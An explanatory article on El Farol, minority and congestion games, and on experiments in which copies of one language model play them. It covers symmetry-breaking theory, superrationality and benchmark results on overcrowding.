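# Experiments with language-model agents in El Farol, minority and common-pool resource games

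## What are these games, and how is a language model made to play them?

El Farol games, minority games and common-pool resource games are simplified models of sharing. Many players draw on something limited, such as seats in a bar, room on a road or fish in a lake. Nobody is in charge, and what each player gets depends on what all the others do. For decades economists and physicists studied such games with simple computer programs and human volunteers. Since 2023 researchers have also had language models play them, very often with copies of the same model as all the players. This setup interests researchers because people and firms now hand tasks to agents that run on a handful of models, and copies of one model may react alike to the same information. Reacting alike hurts the group in some of these games but could save it in others.

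### Arthur's bar

The El Farol problem comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who named it after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go to the bar to hear music. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 come. The people may not confer, and they know only how many came in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 people and otherwise stays at home.

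Suppose everybody used the same good forecasting method. If it predicted 40, all 100 people would go, and if it predicted 80, nobody would. Either forecast would be wrong because people believed it. So there is no single correct way to predict attendance, and Arthur concluded that expectations "will be forced to differ".

He then simulated the problem on a computer. He wrote several dozen simple predictors, copied them many times and gave each of the 100 agents a random set (of 6, 12 or 23, say). One predictor repeated last week's figure, another subtracted that figure from 100, and another repeated the figure from five weeks earlier. With one sample history these gave 35, 65 and 76, so an agent relying on the first would go and an agent relying on either of the others would stay home. Each agent tracked the accuracy of its own predictors and acted on whichever had been most accurate recently.

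Average attendance settled at 60. At any time, about 40% of the predictors in use forecast a crowd and 60% forecast room to spare, although the predictors in each group kept changing. Arthur attributes this to feedback. If 70% of predictors forecast a crowd for a while, only about 30 people come, so predictors that forecast about 30 are rated more accurate, and more people start going again.

This depends on the agents holding different predictors. Arthur noted that if every predictor could only forecast below 60, all 100 agents would always show up, and he left readers to consider what would happen if all agents shared one set. Because the attendance record is public, those agents would score their predictors identically and rely on the same one (ties aside), so attendance would be either 0 or 100. A later summary on his web page, the Santa Fe Institute's *The El Farol Bar Problem*, states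 that the results hold as long as there is "a reasonable diversity" of forecasts.

### The minority game

Three years later, the physicists Challet and Zhang simplified the bar problem into one they could analyse. In their paper, *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, an odd number of players, N, repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less-chosen side win. Players learn only which side won, not how many chose it.

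Each player holds a few strategies, which are lookup tables that list every possible sequence of winning sides over the last m rounds and give a choice for each. With m = 3, a table has eight rows and there are 256 possible tables; with m = 5, there are more than four billion. Players receive their tables at random (two each in the standard version) and keep them throughout the game. After every round, each table that would have picked the winning side earns a point, whether or not its owner used it. Each player then uses their table with the most points in the next round.

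To measure how well the group does, later work gives the choices the values −1 and +1. In the notation of Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, the attendance A is the sum of all the choices in a round, which makes it the gap between the two sides. Its average over time is zero, so the interesting quantity is how much it swings. The volatility is the variance of A divided by the number of players:

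σ²/N = (⟨A²⟩ − ⟨A⟩²) / N

If every player tosses a fair coin, each choice has a variance of 1, the variances add up to N, and dividing by N gives a volatility of 1. For 101 players, the typical gap between the sides is then about ten. A volatility below 1 means that the players split more evenly than they would by tossing coins, and one above 1 means less evenly. Large swings are wasteful because they leave fewer winners, from (N − 1)/2 in the most even split down to one in the most lopsided split that still has a winner.

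In their classic paper *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo found that volatility depends on memory and group size almost entirely through one ratio, α = 2^m/N, the number of distinguishable histories per player. When α is small (short memories, large crowd), volatility is far above 1. As α rises, volatility falls below 1 to a minimum, which later calculations put at α ≈ 0.34 for two tables per player. It then climbs slowly back towards 1, because there are too many histories to exploit and play starts to look random.

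Players perform best when α is about 0.34, and they do worse than coin-tossers only once it falls a little lower. With 101 players and m = 5, where α is about 0.32, Savit and colleagues still measured smaller swings than coin-tossing would give. Menche and de Almeida, in *Think twice*, simplify this slightly, as short accounts usually do, by saying that players cooperate above about 0.34 and do worse than coin-tossers below it. Well below the break-even point, the variance grows with the square of N, so doubling the number of players doubles the volatility.

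Savit and colleagues explain why adaptive players do worse than players who flip coins. When a particular history, such as "1, 1, 0", first occurs, the tables have no relevant record, so the players split more or less at random. Suppose side 1 turns out to be the minority. Every table that assigns side 1 to that history then gains a point. With two random tables each, about three-quarters of the players own at least one such table, and they tend to use it the next time the history occurs. In a group of 1,001, that puts roughly 750 players on side 1, which therefore loses, whereas coin flips would typically miss an even split by about 16. The players crowd onto one side without meaning to follow each other, because they all learned from the same earlier result. The tables that assigned side 0 then gain a point, the scores even out, and the cycle can start again.

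Players synchronise because they all see the same signal, and it matters little whether the signal is true. According to Yeung and Zhang, volatility hardly changes if a random string replaces the true history, provided all players see the same string at the same time. De Martino and Marsili, in *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, report a similar result for a version of the bar problem when players' average inclination to go is close to the bar's capacity.

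Three variations on the game come closer to the situation of copied models. In one, Challet and Zhang replaced the worst player from time to time with a clone of the best. When they let one table mutate in each cloning, the swings shrank over time. When the cloning was perfect, the population filled up with copies of a single successful player and the result was "tremendous waste". This happened even though the clones behaved slightly differently from one another, because each new clone started with its scores at zero and so had a different record.

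In another variation, players choose among their tables at random, with the best table the most likely to be picked. Yeung and Zhang report that this randomness reduces the group's volatility in the crowded range, below the transition, but has no effect on it above the transition.

In the last variation, every player has the same table. *Theory of the evolutionary minority game* points out that if all the players act the same way, they all lose. But each player also has a personal number p, the probability of following the table rather than doing the opposite, and changes it after losing too often. Players with the same table can therefore come to act differently, so they need not all lose together. According to Yeung and Zhang, when rewards and penalties are equal, the population splits into players who nearly always follow the table and players who nearly always oppose it. If the reward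 for winning is just 3% smaller than the penalty for losing, players instead cluster around p = 0.5, which is equivalent to choosing at random.

### Roads, markets and fisheries

The El Farol bar game and the minority game are both congestion games, in which a player's payoff from an option depends on how many others choose it. In the games discussed here, the payoff falls as more players choose the option. Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games in 1973 and proved that they always have at least one pure Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which each player makes a definite choice and nobody gains by switching alone. A simple congestion game is the two-road game that Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave to language-model agents in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. If n of N commuters take a road, the trip lasts 20 + 80n/N minutes. Everyone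 needs 60 minutes if the commuters split evenly and 100 if they all take the same road.

A common-pool resource, by contrast, is a shared stock that regrows but can run out, and from which it is hard to exclude users. One example is a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, where whatever is left at the end of each year doubles, up to the lake's limit of 100. Ten boats can take 5 tonnes each every year indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tonnes double back to 100, but if they take 10 tonnes each, they empty the lake in a year. Overfishing is tempting because a single boat that takes 10 tonnes while the rest take 5 gains 5 tonnes at once, while the resulting loss, a stock 10 tonnes smaller at the start of the next year, is spread over everybody. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, call this outcome by its familiar name, the tragedy of the commons, in which "individual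 avarice" lowers the welfare of the whole. The best-known version for language models is GovSim, a simulation of such commons.

Identical behaviour among copies of one model causes problems in the bar, on the roads and in the minority game, but it can help on the lake. At the bar, the result is equally bad whether a hundred cautious people all stay at home or a hundred eager ones all go, and goodwill doesn't help unless some of them act differently from the rest. On the lake, if every boat follows the same modest rule, the boats need no further coordination. A shared habit of taking too much would still ruin the lake, so the result there depends on which habit the copies share.

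Groups do badly in the crowding games when everyone takes the same action, but people can follow the same rule and still act differently. If each of 100 people goes to the bar with a probability of 0.6, about 60 attend on average. Random choice of this kind is the baseline for judging whether a group coordinates at all.

### How people play

Groups of people are surprisingly good at avoiding overcrowding. The classic laboratory test is the market-entry game, which Reinhard Selten and Werner Güth introduced in 1982. Players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market of limited capacity, and the payoff drops sharply once too many enter. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) summarises 1998 experiments by Amnon Rapoport and colleagues, in which total entry converged near the efficient level while individual behaviour remained hard to predict. This resembles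 Arthur's El Farol model, where average attendance settles near capacity even though the agents keep changing the predictors they use.

Road games give similar results. Rapoport and another team found in 2009 that people playing a routing game approach its equilibrium after enough rounds. In the recent experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, twelve groups of 20 people stayed near an even split between the two roads. But people can herd too. Ezaki and colleagues cite earlier work in which shared traffic information synchronised responses and produced overreaction or persistent swings.

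A good total doesn't show how the benefit is shared, because the same 60 people could fill the bar every week. Robert Hawkins and Robert Goldstone studied turn-taking in a two-player game in which the players must avoid each other and one option has a higher payoff. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, turn-taking became much more common when the players could watch each other move before committing, and some pairs alternated almost perfectly.

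None of this requires anyone to solve the game, largely because people arrive in the laboratory with different temperaments, guesses about others and degrees of patience. Copies of one language model lack this variety unless the experimenter supplies some.

### A language model in the player's seat

A language-model agent in these experiments is a model that a program calls repeatedly with a prompt containing the rules, some history and a choice to make. The program reads the choice from the reply and plays it as the agent's move. When all the agents have moved, the program works out the result and adds the relevant part to the next round's prompts. The model retains nothing between calls, so an agent's only memory of earlier rounds is the text the program includes in its prompt.

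Ezaki and colleagues, for example, used 50 agents in their main experiments, each a separate call to the same March 2026 snapshot of a GPT model. The program assigned roads at random in round 1, and the agents chose from round 2 onwards. Each agent's prompt contained the rules, a mild personal trait (how sensitive the commuter was to lost time), the agent's own road and travel time on each of the previous five days and, in all but one condition, a public broadcast. It also included an instruction to consider how others might react to the same information. Forty runs of 60 rounds produced 118,000 decisions.

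How the history is written matters more than one might expect. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, adapted the 2009 routing experiment for identical agents and varied three things about the record in the prompt:

- whether it covered only the agent's own past choices or everybody's
- whether it gave the payoff or the regret, meaning how much better the best choice would have done
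- whether it was the full running conversation or a compact summary.

Goodyear and colleagues tested all eight combinations. Agents came closer to equilibrium and switched less often when they were given a summary, when they were shown regret, and when they were told less about what others had done. The last finding fits the minority game fairly well, since more shared information also gives everyone more to react to at once, though the study did not test that explanation. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, but newer models are still sensitive to what they are told. Ezaki and colleagues changed a whole population's behaviour by adding one sentence to the broadcast.

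So a result in this field applies to a particular combination of model and prompt. For each experiment, it is worth asking what could make the copies act differently, since they all have the same weights, rules and public announcements. If their prompts were also identical and the program always took the model's most probable answer, 50 agents would all make the same decision.

Sampling breaks that tie. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and a setting called temperature controls how often the program picks one other than the likeliest. At zero it never does, and at higher values it does so more often. But temperature can only spread agents out if the model already gives substantial probability to more than one answer. If "stay at home" has a probability of 99% at the chosen temperature, about one copy in a hundred will go to the bar.

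Agents also differ in their private histories, but less than it might seem. In the two-road game, everyone on the same road has the same travel time, so after the random first round the 50 agents have only two distinct histories, one for each road. Even a full five-day window allows at most 32. Agents with the same history differ only in their assigned trait and the randomness of sampling. Longer memories allow copies of the model to diverge more, much as in the minority game, provided the model uses the differences in their histories.

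Letting agents talk could reduce or increase crowding, since they might agree on who stays at home this week or persuade each other to go. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata and colleagues (2025) let 20 agents move about in a simulated space and exchange messages, without explicitly telling them to want to go to the bar. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) notes that this study was about motivation and group formation, and that it did not systematically compare the agents with analytical baselines or measure how often and how badly they overloaded the bar. The study's attendance figures come from agents that had formed social ties and had a reason to go out, so they are a poor guide to how 50 isolated model calls would behave in the same game.

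## How well could identical players do in principle?

To judge how badly 50 copies of a model have crowded a road, we need to know roughly how well they could have done. In the 1980s, the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter worked on a version of this problem for people. In *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of his magazine columns, Hofstadter (1985) describes a letter he sent to 20 friends. Each friend had to answer C (cooperate) or D (defect), and the answer counted as their move against each of the other 19. If both players in a pair chose C, they earned $3 each, and if both chose D, they earned $1 each. If they chose differently, the one who chose D earned $5 and the other earned nothing. The textbook answer is D, because it earns a player more whatever the others do, but each player earns only $19 if all 20 choose D, compared with $57 if they all choose C.

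Hofstadter's answer was to cooperate (C), though fourteen of his friends defected (D). He argued that if pure reasoning determines the choice, it leads everyone to the same one, so players need only ask whether everyone does better under all-C or all-D. He called players "superrational" if they reason this way and count on one another to do so.

That argument recommends one action to everybody, which is no use at a crowded bar. Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma is closer. A trillionaire writes to 20 people and offers a billion dollars to whoever replies, provided that exactly one of them does, and they may not contact each other. If all 20 reason their way to "reply", nobody wins, and the same goes for "don't reply". What they can share is a rule that uses dice. If each replies with probability p, the chance of exactly one reply is

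20 × p × (1 − p)^19

The chance that exactly one of the 20 people replies is highest when each replies with probability p = 1/20. It is then 0.95^19, or about 38%, with a 36% chance that nobody replies and a 26% chance that more than one person does. As the number of players grows, the highest achievable chance falls towards 1/e, just under 37%.

Many people objected that someone with a bad roll has nothing to lose by replying anyway. Hofstadter answered that a person who would do that never really decided to abide by the die. This reasoning also fails among people who think alike, because everyone with a bad roll would then reply.

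Hofstadter tried a similar game on his readers, a lottery with a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. Anyone could claim any number of entries on a single postcard. He guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. The best rule they could all follow was to roll a die with 6,667 faces and enter once if the right face came up, for an expected prize of nearly $520,000. More than 2,000 postcards arrived, 14 of them claiming a googolplex of entries, and the prize shrank to practically nothing.

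### El Farol with independent choices

The same approach works for the bar. Suppose there are 100 people and 60 places, and a week is overloaded if more than 60 people come (Arthur also counted exactly 60 as overloaded). If everyone goes with probability 0.6, attendance varies around 60 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 4.9, and the bar is overloaded in 46% of weeks. If everyone goes with probability 0.5, the bar is overloaded in only about 2% of weeks, but ten places are empty on average.

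Players who all go with the same probability p do better by aiming below capacity. With p = 0.6, only about 30 people a week have a pleasant evening, because overcrowded weeks spoil the evening for everyone who went. With p = 0.5 the figure is about 49, and no other shared probability does noticeably better. A group that only matches the p = 0.6 result has therefore not done very well.

Experimenters nevertheless tend to use p = C/N, capacity divided by the number of players. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, which tested groups of three and four agents, uses this value as a reference point because it makes average demand equal capacity. The bar is then overloaded in 25.9% of rounds with three agents and one place, and in 31.25% with four agents and two places. The paper also shows that the best p depends on the goal. It awards agents points for staying away from an overloaded bar as well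 as for going to one with room. Under that scoring, three agents with one place collect the most points at p = 1/2, which overloads the bar half the time. An agent that plays for points can therefore seem reckless compared with the capacity baseline even though it is doing what its prompt asked.

### What a little correlation does

All these figures assume that the players' choices are independent. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* derives what happens when they are not. Let Xᵢ be 1 if agent i goes and 0 otherwise, so that attendance A is the sum of the Xᵢ. Each Xᵢ has variance p(1 − p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair, and there are N(N − 1) such pairs. If any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, each covariance is ρp(1 − p), so

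Var(A) = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 100 agents, p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.1, the bracket equals 10.9 and the standard deviation of attendance rises from 4.9 to about 16. A correlation of 0.1 is hard to see in any one pair of agents, because they would make the same choice in 57% of weeks, compared with 52% if they were independent.

This can happen even if the agents aren't deterministic. Suppose each tosses its own coin, but the shared attendance record shifts everyone's probability of going to about 0.45 in some weeks and 0.75 in others. That alone produces a correlation of about 0.1 between the agents' choices.

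The paper's conclusion that correlation makes overload more likely needs a qualification. When average demand equals capacity, overload already happens about half the time, and a wider spread hardly changes this. Correlation mainly makes the overloads larger. If attendance follows a rough bell curve, the average excess in an overloaded week rises from about 4 people to about 13. For the cautious group, with p = 0.5, the same correlation does make overload much more frequent, raising it from 2% to roughly a quarter of weeks. To get back to about 2%, the agents would have to go with a probability of about 0.3, which would leave half the bar's places empty on average.

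Correlation between agents' choices does more harm in larger groups. Independent choices average out, so attendance among 10,000 agents with p = 0.6 has a standard deviation of 49, or half a percent of the group. A correlation of 0.01 multiplies that by ten. Among 100 agents, the same correlation raises the standard deviation from 4.9 to 6.9, which a short experiment could easily miss.

By the same formula, negative correlation makes attendance vary less. Attendance stops varying altogether when ρ = −1/(N − 1), which is about −0.01 for 100 agents. Drawing 60 of the 100 names at random every week produces this correlation.

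### Why identical players cannot split unaided

At the other extreme, ρ = 1, everybody goes or nobody does. Deterministic copies with identical prompts reach this state in week 1 and can't get out, because they share the same record and so receive identical prompts every week. Better reasoning doesn't help, because if one copy concludes "the others will think as I do, so I should do the opposite", all hundred copies conclude the same and make the same choice.

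Lehmann and Rabin (1981) proved a formal version of this result in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*. They used a standard computer science puzzle about shared resources, in which philosophers sit round a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat. They showed that if the philosophers are identical, start in the same state, follow a deterministic program and have no central coordinator, no program can guarantee that anyone eats. In their proof, the philosophers act one step at a time in a fixed order. If their situations are symmetric at the start of a round, they are symmetric again at the end, so one philosopher can never hold two chopsticks while a neighbour holds none.

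The remedy is for each hungry philosopher to pick left or right at random, wait for that chopstick, and put it down again if the other one is taken. The symmetry then breaks with probability one, and somebody eats. To get their impossibility result, Lehmann and Rabin had to rule out different starting states and identification numbers, since either would also have let the philosophers behave differently.

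Players still need a suitable rule for using randomness. Lehmann and Rabin note that under their simple program an unlucky individual can starve while others eat. In *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, Herescu and Palamidessi (2001) found that the Lehmann–Rabin algorithms fail on arrangements more general than a ring, and proposed a different randomised algorithm.

In the El Farol game, 100 copies of the same player can split into two groups if each privately tosses a coin, but the copies within a group remain identical until they toss again. Giving each copy a different number from 1 to 100 distinguishes all of them at once.

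### Numbers, rotas and signals

Numbering the agents from 1 to 100 without repeats can remove the error in attendance completely, if everyone knows the numbering. They then know that exactly 60 agents have a number of 60 or below, and those agents can be the ones who go. Private dice also make the agents different, but they can't provide that knowledge. A fair version divides the agents into five groups of 20 and sends three groups each week in rotation, so attendance is always 60 and each agent goes three weeks out of five. In Platonia, a numbered list of the players would have raised the chance of success from 38% to 100%, which is presumably why the rules forbid players to identify one another.

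A trusted outsider can do the same job. In a correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed in 1974, a device draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and recommends to each player their part in it. No player gains by disobeying if the others obey. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) illustrates this with two radios that share a channel. A radio earns 1 for transmitting alone and nothing for staying silent, and both lose if they transmit at once. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one radio always transmits and the other never does, which is efficient but unfair. In the third, both transmit at random, and the losses from collisions cancel out the gains, so each earns zero on average. If a device flips a fair coin to choose the transmitter, each earns 1/2 on average.

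For the bar, the device could draw 60 names each week. Anyone not drawn would be the 61st visitor and make the bar too crowded to enjoy, so they have no reason to go.

Getting players to obey a mediator is harder when crowding builds up gradually. Mitsche, Saad and Saia (2013), in *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game*, analysed a bar that is unpleasant when too empty as well as when too full, with so many people that no individual affects the outcome. In one case their formulas cover, the bar is perfect with 90% of people there, and the penalty is 2.1 for visiting an empty bar and 1 for either visiting a full bar or staying home. The best equilibrium without a mediator leaves everyone with an average penalty of 1, the same as if the bar did not exist. The best mediator sends 90% of people eleven times out of twelve and nobody the remaining time, which lowers the average penalty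 to about 0.18. The occasional empty night discourages disobedience, because anyone told to stay home has to consider that the bar might be empty. If an empty bar is no worse than home, that risk no longer deters anyone, and Mitsche and colleagues show that the mediator then cannot improve on the ordinary equilibrium.

Superrational players would not need the empty nights, because each player advised to stay home would reason that if they ignored the advice, everyone else given the same advice would ignore it too.

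Agents without assigned numbers or a mediator can still coordinate if the game lasts long enough. Cigler and Faltings gave identical agents a public signal unrelated to the game, such as a digit of a stock price. Each agent keeps a table, initially random, that assigns a channel or silence to every value of the signal. After a collision, an agent switches to silence with some probability. A silent agent watches a channel and can claim it if it is free. The agents settle on a collision-free assignment for each value of the signal, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the numbers of agents and channels. Different values favour different agents, so the result is fairer when the signal has more values.

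Players can do something similar in the bar game. If 65 people come, each of them could start staying home with probability 5/65, and if 58 come, each of those at home could start coming with probability 2/42. After a few such corrections, attendance will usually be exactly 60, and everyone can then repeat their last choice. Cigler and Faltings, in *Symmetric Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Resource Allocation*, build on an older scheme of this kind for two agents, who randomise until they act differently and then follow a convention. More generally, Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2014), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, found that requiring patient players to use the same strategy puts essentially no limit on the payoffs they can reach, although it does limit which payoffs are stable when players are selfish.

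So the coin-toss baseline is a fair standard for a single round, but a low standard for a game of 60 or 100 rounds in which agents see the attendance and remember their own past choices.

### The argument that copies would solve congestion

Put together, these results suggest an optimistic argument about copies of one model:

1. Each agent knows that the others are copies facing the same choice.
2. Each concludes that they will all settle on the same rule, so it looks for the rule that works best if everyone follows it.
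3. Each sees that this rule cannot be a fixed action, and works out a suitable probability or rota.
4. Each can carry the rule out, using random draws that are independent of the others'.
5. If they need to do better than chance, they all pick the same rota without talking.

Therefore demand stays at or close to capacity.

An experimenter can easily test whether agents see the symmetry by telling only some groups that the other players are copies. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* did not tell its agents that the others were language models. The agents therefore had no particular reason to attempt superrational play, and the results provide little evidence about it.

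The step from "we are alike" to "choose the rule that suits us all" is partly a philosophical matter. One of Hofstadter's friends, Sidney Nagel, defected with regret, reasoning that his choice could not affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat theirs as fixed. Another, the writer Martin Gardner, complained of an endless regress in which everyone anticipates everyone else's anticipation. An experiment can record how a model reasons but can't show whether that reasoning is correct. Hofstadter's argument is stronger for copies of a model than it was for his friends. He had to assume that 20 people would think alike, and they didn't. Copies with the same prompt and no sampling randomness would think alike, but their choices become less closely linked as their prompts and histories diverge.

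An experimenter can also test whether agents work out the rule. This involves asking each agent what probability it intends to use and why, and checking whether it leaves a margin below capacity.

Choosing a probability and acting on it are separate skills. An agent may say it will attend with probability 0.5 and then stay home 95 times out of 100, which repeated calls with an identical prompt would reveal. Whether the agents choose independently of one another needs a separate check. If all 100 agents used the last digit of last week's attendance as their random number, each agent's choices would look random over time, but all of them would make the same choice every week.

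Thinking alike could really help agents agree on a rota. There are more than 10^28 ways to choose 60 agents out of 100, and strangers might struggle to converge on one of them. Copies that know their own numbers would probably all find the same scheme obvious, such as starting with the lowest numbers and moving along each week. An experimenter can test this simply by numbering the agents and forbidding messages. Without numbers, the agents have to drop out and join at random, so the experiment has to report exact attendance and run long enough to give them a chance to coordinate.

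## Do the agents keep demand near capacity in El Farol and minority games?

*How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 models on GAMA-Bench, a set of eight multi-player games that includes El Farol. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but they are still worth examining because the early GPT-4 scored far below the older and weaker GPT-3.5.

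### Ten agents and six places

Ten agents running on the same model, at temperature 1, play 20 rounds at a bar with room for six. An agent that goes gets 10 points if at most six turn up and nothing otherwise, while one that stays home always gets 5. Each agent's instructions are to maximise its fun, and to go if it predicts that fewer than 60% of the players will. In the version that Huang and colleagues scored, agents that stay home do not learn how many went.

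The score measures how far attendance is from six. A group that hits six every time gets 100 and a group that never goes gets 0. With these settings, the formula works out as

score = 100 − 16.7 × (average distance from six people)

If all ten agents go every time, they exceed capacity by four people and score 33.3, the most a group can score if its members always make the same choice as one another. If each agent went with probability 0.6, independently of the others, attendance would differ from capacity by 1.2 people on average and the group would score about 80. With probability 0.5, it would score about 75.

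No model's average score reached 80. The smallest Llama 3.1 model did best, with 75.7. Three versions of GPT-3.5 scored between 64 and 75, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 23.0.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 agents went to the bar about half the time, whether it had room for few people or many. That rate works quite well when the bar holds 60% of the players, so GPT-3.5 did well at that capacity by coincidence, not because it understood the game.

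Huang and colleagues attribute GPT-4's low score to its agents' cautious preference for staying home. A score of 23.0 means that attendance differed from capacity by 4.6 people on average, so if the bar never overfilled, only one or two of the ten agents typically went. Hidden attendance probably made this habit harder to lose, because an agent that always stays home collects its 5 points and never learns whether the bar has room. GPT-3.5's agents tended to go in the first round, find the bar crowded and stay home, and then take several rounds to notice that there was room again.

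The benchmark score doesn't settle whether GPT-4 played badly, because it measures attendance, while the prompt made fun the goal. If all ten agents go with probability 0.6, which Huang and colleagues treat as the optimal strategy, the bar is too full so often that each agent earns only about 5.1 points a round, barely more than the 5 for staying home. GPT-4's agents would have earned about 5.7 each, with one or two of them going and the bar never too full. Agents who decided by coin toss would earn 6.2, and the best shared probability, about 0.4, would earn them 6.6 but a benchmark score of only 64. The group does best when exactly six go every time, which gives an average of 8 points each. Any split with six at the bar and four at home is also an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, although Huang and colleagues write that the game has none. A seventh visitor would get 0 points instead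 of the 5 for staying home, and a visitor who left would get 5 instead of 10.

Some agents also chose wrongly in two variations where the right choice didn't depend on anyone else, so difficulty predicting one another can't explain their mistakes. In one, the bar had room for everybody, so going always paid 10 and staying home always paid 5. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score there means that about a third of its agents stayed home on average. In the other, the capacity was zero, and about a quarter of the agents on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 still went.

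A group's score can depend heavily on sampling. The same Llama model scored 64.2 in its default run at temperature 1, but only 6.7 at temperature 0. Ten agents would score 6.7 if they all went in four rounds and all stayed home in the other sixteen, though other patterns could produce the same score. GPT-4o scored 66.7 at temperature 0, twice the limit for agents who always choose alike. Small irregularities in how the model was served may have made its agents differ, and their separate histories may then have preserved those differences.

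GPT-4o averaged 70, but its scores varied widely across five runs with the same prompt and settings. The runs scored 95.0, 87.5, 70.8, 55.0 and 41.7. In the best run, attendance missed six by only 0.3 people on average, and independent random choices would almost never come that close over 20 rounds. The agents in that run must have coordinated somehow, most likely because about six of them kept going and the rest kept staying home. In the worst run, attendance missed six by 3.5 people on average.

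### Overcrowding in small groups

GPT-4's agents left the bar nearly empty, but Dhwanil Mori and Neil Johnson of George Washington University report overcrowding in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (February 2026). They ran 43 experiments with three or four agents, one or two places and between 30 and 100 rounds. Each agent saw the attendance in the last five to ten rounds and its own results, and was prompted to pick the winning action as often as possible.

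The agents also had personas. The neutral persona added nothing to the prompt, and the other five added a sentence or two each:

- The risk-averse agent prefers to avoid crowds and stays home when in doubt.
- The contrarian likes to do the opposite of what most people will do.
- The trend-follower believes that patterns repeat, so low attendance will stay low.
- The optimist expects that the bar won't be too crowded.
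- The pessimist assumes that everyone else will show up.

In some runs the program flipped 15% of the agents' decisions at random. In others it relied on sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

With four agents and two places, larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the bar in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. Four agents who each went with probability 1/2 would overload the bar in 31.25% of rounds.

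Mori and Johnson also tried groups of three agents with the same persona, in a bar with one place. Three risk-averse agents overloaded the bar in 25% of rounds, three contrarians in 70%, three trend-followers in 81% and three optimists in 89%, against a random baseline of 25.9%. These groups used only the larger models. Mori and Johnson do not break the results down by model, so the three agents in a group may not have been copies of one model.

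They conclude that language-model agents do no better than calibrated random choice and often do much worse, and that more capable models make the outcome even worse. Attendance also ran slightly above capacity in the spatial study by Takata and colleagues, so overcrowding isn't unique to this experiment. But the payoffs in these 43 runs give agents a reason to crowd the bar.

### What the payoffs reward

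At Arthur's bar, somebody who stays home on a quiet night misses a pleasant evening. In these experiments, staying home on a quiet night counts as a loss:

| | Bar within capacity | Bar overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes | +1 | −1 |
| Agent stays home | −1 | +1 |

An agent who stays home wins only if the bar is overloaded. If attendance never exceeded capacity, everyone who stayed home would score −1 every round, and agents who want to win as often as possible have no reason to accept that.

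To find how often selfish but sensible players would overload the bar, suppose there are N agents and C places, and each agent goes independently with the same probability p. For any one agent, let B be the number of others who go. The agent wins by going if B is at most C − 1, because there is still room, and wins by staying home if B is at least C + 1. If B is exactly C, it loses either way, because going would overload the bar and staying home leaves it just full. In a symmetric equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own probability, going and staying home must be equally likely to win.

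With three agents and one place, going wins if neither of the others goes, and staying wins if both do:

(1 − p)² = p²

So p = 1/2, and at least two of the three agents go in 50% of rounds.

With four agents and two places, going wins if at most one of the other three goes, and staying wins if all three do:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

This gives p ≈ 0.65. The bar is overloaded when three or four agents go, which happens with probability

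4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ ≈ 0.57

Selfish players in equilibrium would overload the bar 57% of the time. The smaller models did so about as often, at 53.8%. Only the larger models, at 72.5%, were clearly above the equilibrium rate.

The payoffs don't explain why the larger models' agents went to the bar too often. If the four agents chose independently and with the same probability, each must have gone about 74% of the time to overload the bar in 72.5% of rounds. In such a group, an agent wins about 17% of the time by going and about 41% by staying home. The attendance record showed three or four people at the bar in most rounds, so an agent trying to win should have stayed home more often.

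The 31.25% baseline is still useful because four players who could agree on one probability for everyone would win most often at p = 1/2, with 1.25 winners per round on average compared with 1.11 in the selfish equilibrium. So the smaller models' agents did roughly what selfish players would do, and fell short of what players who reasoned as a group would do. With three agents and one place, p = 1/2 is both the selfish equilibrium and the best choice for the group. Overload in half of all rounds is therefore the right benchmark for agents who play for points, though an engineer who wants to protect the resource should use 25.9%.

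Three agents with one place are playing the minority game. If one agent goes, that agent wins, and if two go, the one at home wins. Going and staying are interchangeable, so a round with two visitors overloads the bar but has as many winners as a round with one. The persona results look less alarming when judged by winners. Assuming again that agents choose independently and alike, the contrarians averaged 0.69 winners per round and the risk-averse agents 0.66, although the contrarians overloaded the bar nearly three times as often. The optimists and trend-followers went so often that they did worse than coin-tossers on points too.

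Mori and Johnson also list a version with three agents and two places. An agent who stays home always loses, because at most two others can go and the bar can't be overloaded. Going is therefore never worse than staying. If all three agents follow this logic, they all go every time and all lose, and none of them can do better by changing their choice alone. The random baseline is 29.6% overload, while agents who followed their instructions perfectly could easily reach 100%.

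### Too eager or too alike?

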